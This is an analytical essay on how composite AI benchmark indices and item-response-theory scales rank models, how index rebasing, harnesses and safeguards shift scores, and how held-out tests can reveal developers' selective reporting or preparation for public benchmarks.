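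The weights matter most when two models have different strengths. In October, GPT-6 Astra was 11 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index. More than 4 of those points came from Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra led by 29 percentage points. That test makes up 15% of the total, and the index didn't include it before October.

The scoring of each test also involves choices. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine work across several business applications, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks one of the task's rules, however much of the work it finished. A third of the weight of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, goes to how well a model avoids giving wrong answers when it doesn't know the right one. An evaluator who cared less about made-up answers would rank some models differently.

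Cloutier and colleagues instead set the best result of each era to 100, score the other models relative to it, and average four benchmarks with equal weight. Scoring relative to the best result prevents a benchmark on which even the best model scores 30% from counting for less than an easy one. On the earliest set, GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 75.7 and Llama-2-70B gets 39.9. But they chose the four benchmarks by personal taste and popularity, and equal weights are also a choice.

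Anyone can check an average by hand, but every model has to take every test. On 2 November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a total on version 5.0 of the index, which had come out the month before.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different papers. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It uses the simplest version of the theory, with one parameter for each question:

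p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It moves towards 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and towards zero as it falls below. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

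The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI reports model ability on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point lead means roughly ten times the odds of solving a task (CAISI states this as three times the odds for every 200 points). In its spring 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's are about 1 to 14, a success rate of about 7%.

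On easier tasks, the same 460-point gap leaves the two models' success rates proportionally closer. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 90% of the time, the formula gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a success rate of about 39%, and where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, about 88%. This is why a saturated benchmark hides large differences in ability.

The 14-fold figure applies to single tasks, not to benchmark percentages. GPT-5.5 is 511 points above GPT-5.4 mini, which means about 19 times the odds of solving any one task. But on the security challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and GPT-5.4 mini scored 32%, which is only about five times the odds. The ratio is smaller because a benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties, and those that are trivial or hopeless for both models don't separate them.

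### How models that took different tests can share a scale

Suppose an old model solves 50% of an old test and 20% of a new one, and a new model has taken only the new test and solved 50% of it. The old model took both tests, so its results can be used to estimate the new model's score on the old test. For simplicity, assume that all the tasks within each test are equally hard. The old model's odds of solving a task are 1 on the old test and 1/4 on the new one, so the new test is harder by a factor of four in odds. The new model's odds are 1 on the new test, so they should be 4 on the old one, which is a score of 80%.

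Many models and tests provide many such links, and the fitting procedure uses them all at once. CAISI combined 35 models and 16 benchmarks for its chart of progress over time. The procedure can also place a model that is missing a result. Technical problems affected GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and CAISI gives no score for it there. The model's results on the other tests still place it at 749 on the scale. But no statistical method could put the old and new tests on one scale if no model had taken both.

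IRT scores still depend on weights. CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so that a domain with hundreds of tasks doesn't outweigh one with a few dozen. Someone who thinks software engineering matters more than contest mathematics has as much reason to object to this weighting as to an average.

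The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The method for putting models that took different benchmarks on one scale appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. CAISI's formula has no slope, so using it means assuming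 that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together using Bayesian methods, which produce a range of plausible values for each. It reports the average as a model's score, along with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because results near 0% or 100% provide little information about its ability.

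The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would change nothing. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score is meaningful only in relation to other scores. When the index came out, Epoch found that a difference of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete.

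### What moves a score when the model stays the same

Kimi K3 scored 57 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index in July, ranking third (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it scored 44 on version 4.3. The switch to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which kept the older test's 10% weight, alone lowered the score by about 7 points.

Artificial Analysis deliberately rebases its index, replacing tests so that scores start again from a lower level. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below after the change to version 4.0 in January 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 64.9 on that version. It scored 60 on version 4.1 in July and 50 on version 4.3 in September. The index had nine numbered versions between January and early December 2026.

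Rebasing lowers models' scores by different amounts, so the gaps between them change. Kimi K3 was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 in July and 6 points behind in September. On 3 September, in the first week of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis described the model's performance on the index as similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A new version of the index the next day put GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead. By 9 September, after another new version, it was 6 points ahead, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a customer could have reached opposite conclusions about upgrading within the week. The later versions are probably the better guide, because the old tests had become too easy to show the difference.

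Changing the grader has a smaller effect. Language models grade many of the answers, and in August Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of the older graders with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated another test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

Reasoning effort can change a model's score as much as a rebase of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 on low effort and 66 on maximum, where it produced 11 times as many tokens. The second-highest setting scored 65 at $2.72 per task, and maximum effort added one point at $3.76 per task. Kimi K3 on low effort scores just 17 on the current index. If one model is run on maximum effort and another on low, the difference in their scores mostly reflects how much the evaluator was willing to spend.

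The harness changes scores in less visible ways. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0 in different harnesses, so harder tasks may not explain all of K3's fall. GDP.pdf tests models with questions about long professional documents. Artificial Analysis extracts the text and supplies page images, while Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original file to the model's provider. The two also use different graders. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with Surge AI's, although the questions are the same.

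A token budget limits how long a model can keep trying. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and a million for two other tests. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks the likely reasons are the budget, the prompt and the software around the model. A strict budget penalises a model that reaches the right answer slowly, which is fair if the user also has a budget but misleading if the aim is to find out whether the model can solve the problem at all. Since CAISI uses the same budgets and software for every model, comparisons between its own scores are more trustworthy than comparisons with another evaluator's.

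Safeguards can cause another model to answer some of the questions. Anthropic screened requests to Claude Fable 5 for dangerous subjects and either refused the ones it flagged or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that Vals AI, another testing firm, published results both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, which moved it from 2nd place to 94th. Its overall score on Vals AI's index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

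On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the private test questions for 30 days. The score with fallback is the sensible one for a buyer because it describes the service being sold. A buyer in biology or computer security should also look at the score without fallback.

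A score should be reported with its effort setting and treatment of refusals, as well as its date and index version. Raschka sets a good example by keeping version 4.3.2 and version 5.0 scores in separate fields and leaving a model's entry blank if it has no score on that version.

### Comparing models over time

The best score on the Intelligence Index was 69 in August 2025 and 61 when the blogger datamager checked in the summer of 2026, although the best models had clearly improved. Rebasing helps the index compare current models, which is its purpose, but it also means the scores can't be used to track progress over time.

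Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory (IRT) to put models released years apart on one scale. The company says this scale stays consistent over time. When a harder test is added, low scores on it count as evidence that the test is difficult, so the models keep their positions on the scale. The company's *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart countries, laboratories and open-weight models over time, and the Intelligence Index for current rankings.

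To see what difference this makes, datamager built a similar scale from Artificial Analysis' published results. It puts OpenAI's o1 at 1200, GPT-5 at 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1900. The same data that seemed to show a fall from 69 to 61 show a rise of more than 300 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on this scale never change once published. Epoch refits its whole index whenever new results come in, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if it hasn't been retested. Frozen scores are easier to cite, but they preserve any early mistakes.

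Both approaches have trouble comparing models released years apart. The link between 2023 and 2026 depends on models tested on benchmarks from both periods, and recent models score close to 100% on most of the old ones. Differences between models a year apart are probably sound, but the scale can't support a claim that progress from 2023 to 2024 was exactly as large as progress from 2025 to 2026.

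### Drawing the line

An index ranks models, but someone still has to decide how far down the ranking the frontier extends. A fixed cutoff score is the simplest rule and the worst, because scores can shift when the test changes. In July, six laboratories had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index. On version 4.3 in September, only three models scored above 50, according to Artificial Analysis: Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and Claude Opus 5 at 51. Four laboratories no longer had a model above the cutoff, mainly because the test had become harder.

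A better rule has to start from how precise the scores are. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. If they are a random sample of all such tasks, a model that solves 60% of them has a true rate between about 48% and 72%. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the random variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from having only 66 tasks. Terminal-Bench has a 10% weight in the index, so it adds about 1.2 points of uncertainty either way. A rough calculation that includes the other small tests brings the total to about 3 points. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because both attempt the same tasks, but a lead of 1 or 2 points, such as Claude Opus 5.5's 58 to GPT-6 Astra's 57 in October, is still best treated as a tie.

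CAISI publishes 95% intervals, which make it easier to judge whether one model is better than another. GPT-5.4 mini scores 749 ± 46 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 ± 28. The 51-point difference has a margin of error of about 54 if the two errors are independent, so CAISI's data don't establish which is better. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 ± 40 points, or about 11 to 18 times the odds, which is an imprecise estimate but a clear lead.

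Epoch AI has published enough scores and intervals to compare several rules on the same data, which run to 19 May 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score, 159.4, with an interval from 155.8 to 167.5.

| Rule for counting as frontier | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.4 mini (148.7) | Qwen3-Max (144.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval overlaps the leader's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
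| Score falls inside the leader's interval | No | No | No | No |
| Within 5 points of the leader | Yes | No | No | No |
| Within 8 points of the leader | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Above the largest gap near the top | No | No | No | No |
| At most a year behind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Overlapping intervals are a poor test on their own. Qwen3-Max qualifies at more than 14 points behind the leader because its interval is wide, from 139.8 to 159.4. Kimi K2.5 scored higher, at 148.2, but fails because its interval is narrower. The test therefore makes it easier for models to qualify when there is little evidence about them. It also overstates the uncertainty, since much of it seems to affect all the models together and would cancel out in a direct comparison. Using only the leader's interval avoids the first problem, but then the result depends on how thoroughly people have tested the leader.

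Scores often have no natural break to use as a cutoff, even though a break would seem more objective than a chosen number. The largest gap near the top of Epoch's list is the 1.1 points between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, and a cutoff there would leave only one model in the frontier, which is too few to be useful. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the published scores run from 53 down to 36 with no gap of more than 3 points. A break can also disappear when someone releases a model that scores inside it.

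The time limit is generous, as it was in the previous section's example. The threshold is 147.3, the score of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, and even GPT-5.4 mini passes it. This rule requires scores for last year's leader and this year's candidates on the same scale, so it suits the ECI or the Progress Index. It can be used with the Intelligence Index only if someone runs the old leader on the new tests.

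The most practical rule for a buyer is to count a model as frontier if it scores within a fixed distance of the leader. The distance is arbitrary, but on an IRT scale it can be translated into a difference in performance. When the ECI began, a model five points behind the leader had about half the leader's time horizon. On CAISI's scale, a model 200 points behind solves about a quarter of the tasks that the leader solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was 261 points behind GPT-5.5, give or take about 39, so it was outside a 200-point limit even at the favourable end of that range. With a 250-point limit, the result would be undecided, and an evaluator should report it as such.

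Distance on the Intelligence Index has no such interpretation, and the choice of limit greatly affects which models qualify. On October's scores, a 5-point limit excludes both Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 10-point limit admits only Gemini 4 Argon, and a 12-point limit admits both. The leaders also change. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place, according to Artificial Analysis. Anyone using a distance rule should choose the limit before looking at the scores and check it again after each rebase.

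### What one number hides

Many researchers dislike composite scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds, where it fails or whether its abilities extend beyond the test. Mistral Large 4, for example, scores 26 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science, so a customer who wanted it for office work would underestimate it by relying on the total. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber, so a model might score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

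The one-parameter formula in item response theory (IRT) assumes that if one model has 14 times another's odds of success on a coding task, it also has 14 times the odds on a physics task. Real models are stronger in some subjects than others, so the gap between two models varies by subject, and a single figure is at best an average of those gaps.

A composite score can also be a poor guide to how useful a model is in practice. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the composite they built. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks. Earlier, GPT-5.2 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests without giving users a better experience.

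A shared scale is useful because the usual alternative is a table of tests chosen by the developer, rather than a careful profile of each model's strengths. A developer with results on twenty benchmarks can publish only the eight on which its model comes closest to the leaders, and every number will be true. On a shared scale, an outsider can work out the ability those eight scores imply and compare it with the ability implied by a fuller set of tests. If the first is much higher, the developer has probably been selective or has trained for those tests. CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro well below the level suggested by DeepSeek's own choice of tests.

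This reply is convincing for choosing between models, provided that people use the total to rule models out and check the separate scores before accepting one. It is less convincing if developers have trained for the common benchmarks, because the fuller set of scores is inflated too. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It still thinks the ECI may overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the real gap between those models and the closed ones is larger than the index shows.

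## Checking scores against tests the developer has not seen

A benchmark score overstates a model's ability if the developer prepared the model for that benchmark. Most well-known benchmarks are public, so developers can usually find the questions, and often the answers. Epoch AI suspects developers of open-weight models in particular of such preparation, but public scores can't show whether it is right, because preparation and real ability both raise scores. An evaluator needs held-out tests, whose tasks or answers developers have had no chance to train on.

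### How a score can exceed ability

In the simplest case, test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data, which is called contamination. This can happen by accident, since people discuss benchmark questions on web pages that developers later collect. Suppose a model could solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30. It gets those 30 right and about 42 of the other 70, for a score of 72%. If it is then tested on 100 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, its score drops to about 60%, while a model that never saw the old questions scores about the same on both sets.

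*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* suggests that contamination may be one reason models scored close to the maximum on three tests that Artificial Analysis dropped in January 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on one of them, a 2025 high-school mathematics contest. The article adds that researchers may tune a model to a particular test without realising it.

A developer can train on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 489 problems from 12 public code projects, including Django and matplotlib. Anyone can collect other bug reports from the same projects and train a model on them. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind won't reveal this, because it has practised that kind of question. The score falls only when the form of the task changes, for example from fixing a bug in Django to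 rewriting a whole program in another language. Some of the gain is real, since the model has become better at fixing Django, but it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of software engineering in general.

A developer can make its model look closer to the leader without any special training, by publishing results selectively. In the earlier example, the developer publishes only its eight most favourable results out of twenty. If its model trails the leader by 10 points on average, and the gap varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 8 points, the published results will show an average gap of under 3 points. To detect this, somebody has to run the other twelve benchmarks.

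Chance has a similar effect when a developer submits many variants of a model and announces only the one that scores best. If ten equally good variants have scores that vary by a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will on average be 4 or 5 points above their true level. That variant will lose most of the extra points on a fresh set of questions, even if the questions are in the same style. The drop looks like mild contamination, but whoever runs the leaderboard can tell the difference because they can see how many variants the developer submitted.

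A prompt can also suit one test or one model unusually well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mathematics scores for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, using a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. It is word for word the standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, which Artificial Analysis reproduces in its methodology. Z.ai may have trained the model heavily on that format, or a clearly marked answer may be easier to grade. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored close to GPT-5.4 mini on contest mathematics instead of close to GPT-5.5. When a prompt has been tuned to a model, rewording it changes that model's score more than it changes other models' scores, even though the questions stay the same.

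### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the nine benchmarks CAISI ran, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, to rule out that a faulty set-up was lowering the model's scores. Two of the nine benchmarks were held out: the semi-private part of the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI's own unpublished test, PortBench. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version behaves like the old one.

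The results fall into two groups. On six tests, all public, V4 Pro was at most 7 points behind GPT-5.5. SWE-Bench Verified, where it scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81%, had the largest gap of the six. On the other three it was more than 30 points behind: 44% to 78% on PortBench, 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2, and 32% to 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of computer-security challenges. (CAISI estimated the 32% from part of the set.)

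DeepSeek's V4 Pro did much better on one public test than on two held-out ones, but this may not be because DeepSeek trained for the public tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a public set of hard science problems, and 44% and 46% on the held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.5 scored 78% or 79% on all three, so they were about equally hard for it. But FrontierScience may just be poor at separating strong models from weaker ones, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, also scored 74% on it and only 41% on PortBench. The largest gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 was on the security challenges, which are also public.

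CAISI's results are good evidence that V4 Pro was weaker than DeepSeek's figures implied, but they don't show why. The best-supported explanation is that DeepSeek published scores selectively, since none of the three tests with large gaps appears in its technical report. DeepSeek had no access to PortBench, but it could have reported a score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

Matching DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, shows that the model was answering questions properly. It doesn't show whether the set-up suited the model on PortBench and the security challenges, which require many steps of work inside a harness. CAISI used a generic harness with a fixed token budget. If V4 Pro worked less well in it than in the harness its developer had in mind, part of the 34-point gap on PortBench comes from the set-up.

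### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It also said the model's capability was "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" at similar token use. CAISI's report, dated 8 July, supports the first claim but not the second. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but CAISI found its overall ability to be on par with that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

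On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The margins of error for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are about 4 points each, so the 19-point difference between them is too large to be due to chance. CAISI's report has no capability score for Opus 4.7, but the even older Opus 4.6 had reached 60% in May. Z.ai's claim looks much more believable from the saturated public tests alone, where GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond (91.4% to 90.9%) and on two of the three mathematics contests.

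CAISI gave the American models one advantage by testing Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards turned off, to measure their full capability. Ordinary customers might get less from these models, particularly on security work, but the safeguards are unlikely to matter for rewriting command-line programs.

CAISI's two reports together let us compare how much each model's score drops between a public software test and an unpublished one. The last column uses odds because percentage points can mislead when scores are near the top of a test, where they have less room to differ.

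| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) | Odds of success fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 1.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 4.4 |

The two Chinese models dropped about as much as GPT-5.4 mini and no more than Opus 4.8, which suggests that preparing for SWE-Bench isn't mainly a Chinese or open-weight habit. GPT-5.5 is the unusual model in the table because it hardly dropped. Opus 4.8 gained 8 points on SWE-Bench Verified over Opus 4.6 and almost nothing on PortBench. One pair of tests isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic improved the model on tasks like those in SWE-Bench or made it better at fixing bugs without working on translating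 programs.

So PortBench refutes Z.ai's claim to have matched the recent Opus models, at least for this kind of software work, but it doesn't show that Z.ai gamed the public tests more than its American rivals did.

### The lag on public and private tests

A 2026 study posted on an online forum compared public and private tests over a longer period. It used about 110 data points from 9 public and 8 private benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones. Each benchmark was divided by score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and the lag was the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek R1 crossed on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

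The authors found a current lag of roughly 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since. They concluded that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half but are still useful.

The extra lag of about four months on private tests may not come entirely from preparation for public ones, because the two groups of benchmarks also differ in other ways. The authors found that only three of the nine public tests had scores from a single independent evaluator that ran every model under comparable conditions. Several of the others include scores that developers reported themselves, using whatever settings they chose. That would shorten the public lag even if no model had ever seen a test question. The subjects differ as well. All three of the study's reasoning benchmarks are private, and the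 lag is longest on reasoning, so the authors couldn't tell whether the subject or the privacy was responsible.

Some errors would make the lag measured on private tests too long. Owners of private tests often use another company's copy of a Chinese model to avoid sending the tests to its developer. Those copies can contain subtle faults that lower the score. CAISI avoids this by running the weights itself. The private tests are also not fully secret, and the clearest leaks favour closed models. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and evaluators had sent ARC-AGI tasks to closed models through their developers' services. If that raised the closed models' scores, those models crossed the thresholds too early.

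Finally, the first model to cross a threshold has often done so with a little luck. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck. The study is reasonable evidence that the lag is longer on private tests, but it isn't precise enough to show how much of the difference is due to gaming.

### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

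In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of held-out tests in its index from 20% to 40%, saying this would make the index harder to game. Version 4.3 raised the weight to 45% later that month. Version 5, published on 27 October, raised it to 60%, so for the first time most of the index used private tasks or held-out answers.

In version 5, Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 (a private test written by the company Cognition) and Terminal-Bench-Science (70 tasks), giving each 15% of the weight. To make room, it halved the weight of GDP.pdf and removed GDPval-AA (office and professional tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts).

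It also revised three of the tests it kept. It replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. It cut the physics test CritPt from 70 questions to 40 because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on all five attempts, and it removed the public questions from AA-Omniscience, along with those that had become too easy.

The effect on open-weight models was large. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader widened from 3 points to 12, and the best models whose weights anyone could already download were 26 points behind.

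The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was already 45% private before version 5, which moved 30% of the weight away from existing public tests, half to a private test (FrontierCode 2.0) and half to another public one (Terminal-Bench-Science). This is a smaller change than 杨 (2026) describes in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, which attributes the wider gap to the replacement of most public questions with private ones, along with more weight on practical multi-step tasks. It is also limited support for the many readers who took the wider gap as proof that private tests had exposed the open-weight models.

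Multiplying each test's gap by its weight shows where the 12 points come from. The FrontierCode figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is from 杨, and the others are from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Private? | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
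| CritPt v2, hard questions | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | Three of five | 50% | – | – | about 0.5 |

More than half of the gap comes from two tests that aren't private. The three private tests in the last row (AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and AA-Omniscience) make up 35% of the index, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost level with Opus 5.5 across that row as a whole.

### Less gaming or different tasks

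The tests that Artificial Analysis removed also mattered. On GDPval-AA, which had 10% of the weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro was rated 1846 and Opus 5.5 was rated 1866, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On the usual Elo scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis therefore moved weight from a test on which the two models were nearly equal to tests on which they were 20 to 25 points apart. The two new benchmarks account for almost 7 points of the new 12-point gap. If the models had tied on the removed tests, this change alone would explain most of the increase from the earlier 3-point gap.

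That supports the explanation that the mix of tasks changed, but it doesn't rule out gaming. GDPval-AA was public, so Moonshot AI could have trained for it. If it did, removing that test would have revealed the true gap. Terminal-Bench-Science is also public, but it is new, and for the first few months a public test is almost as good as a private one because developers have had little time to prepare for it.

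The HLE-Diamond result is harder to explain by gaming. Humanity's Last Exam had been public for well over a year, and developers widely reported scores on it. If Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highly mainly because it had trained on public questions, it should have done well there. Instead, its 31-point gap on HLE-Diamond is the widest in the table. A weakness in specialised knowledge is a more likely explanation, unless the closed models' developers had trained on the questions and Moonshot AI hadn't.

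Comparing public and private tests within a subject gives contradictory answers for coding and science. In coding, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trails by 20 points on the private FrontierCode 2.0, as one would expect if the public test had been gamed. In science, it trails by 25 points on the public test but by only 16 on the private one. The coding result is also ambiguous, because Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, almost the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat both with 28%.

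Private tests don't always produce a gap between models, either. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* reports scores from Vals AI's index, which it describes as using private data and one fixed harness. Kimi K3 scored 74.7% on the index and Claude Fable 5 scored 75.1%. On a test of finding answers in 200-page credit agreements, they scored 71.6% and 71.8%. Gradient is a company's blog, not a neutral evaluator, and the index also includes the public SWE-Bench Verified. Still, if keeping a test private were enough to produce a wide gap, the credit agreement test should have shown one.

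To separate the two explanations, an evaluator has to vary whether the questions are public or private while keeping the kind of task the same. This means having the same writers produce a private version of a public test, with the same subjects and difficulty, and running both models on both versions. Suppose a closed model scores 70% on the public version and 68% on the private one. If an open-weight model scores 66% and 50%, its score has dropped 14 points more than the closed model's, and preparation is the likely cause. If it instead scores 52% and 50%, it was always weaker at this kind of task, and the older index missed the weakness because it tested something else.

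Artificial Analysis has already built most of what one such comparison needs. With version 5, it published a set of AA-Omniscience questions calibrated to give the same results as the private set. Developers can now train on the published questions, deliberately or not. If a model released in 2027 scores much higher on the public set than on the private one, while its rivals score the same on both, that will be good evidence of gaming. Nothing similar exists yet for Terminal-Bench-Science or HLE-Diamond, which contributed most to the gap.

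### Objections to private tests

Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers, ambiguous instructions or tasks that happen to suit one company's model. Public tests improve because people find such faults. Private tests can have them too, and Artificial Analysis had to revise ambiguous and mistaken questions in its private AA-Omniscience. A test's owner can reduce the problem by publishing sample tasks, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase, and by releasing retired questions. CAISI has promised a full description of PortBench. None of this is as good as being able to rerun the test, so a verdict shouldn't rest on a single private benchmark. A hidden fault in one private test matters much less if a second, from an unrelated owner, supports the same verdict.

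A test that only the developer can see is worse than a public one. Moonshot AI tested its models on difficult questions it had assembled itself, and reported that the share of false statements in their answers fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody outside the company can check whether the improvement is real.

Private tests are also harder to keep secret from developers of closed models than from developers of open-weight models. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send it the questions, usually through a service that the developer or a partner runs. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so the developer never sees the questions. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way but used cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models. ARC Prize calls part of its test "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. Contracts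 that forbid providers from keeping the questions help, but over time developers of closed models still have more opportunities to learn what is in a private test.

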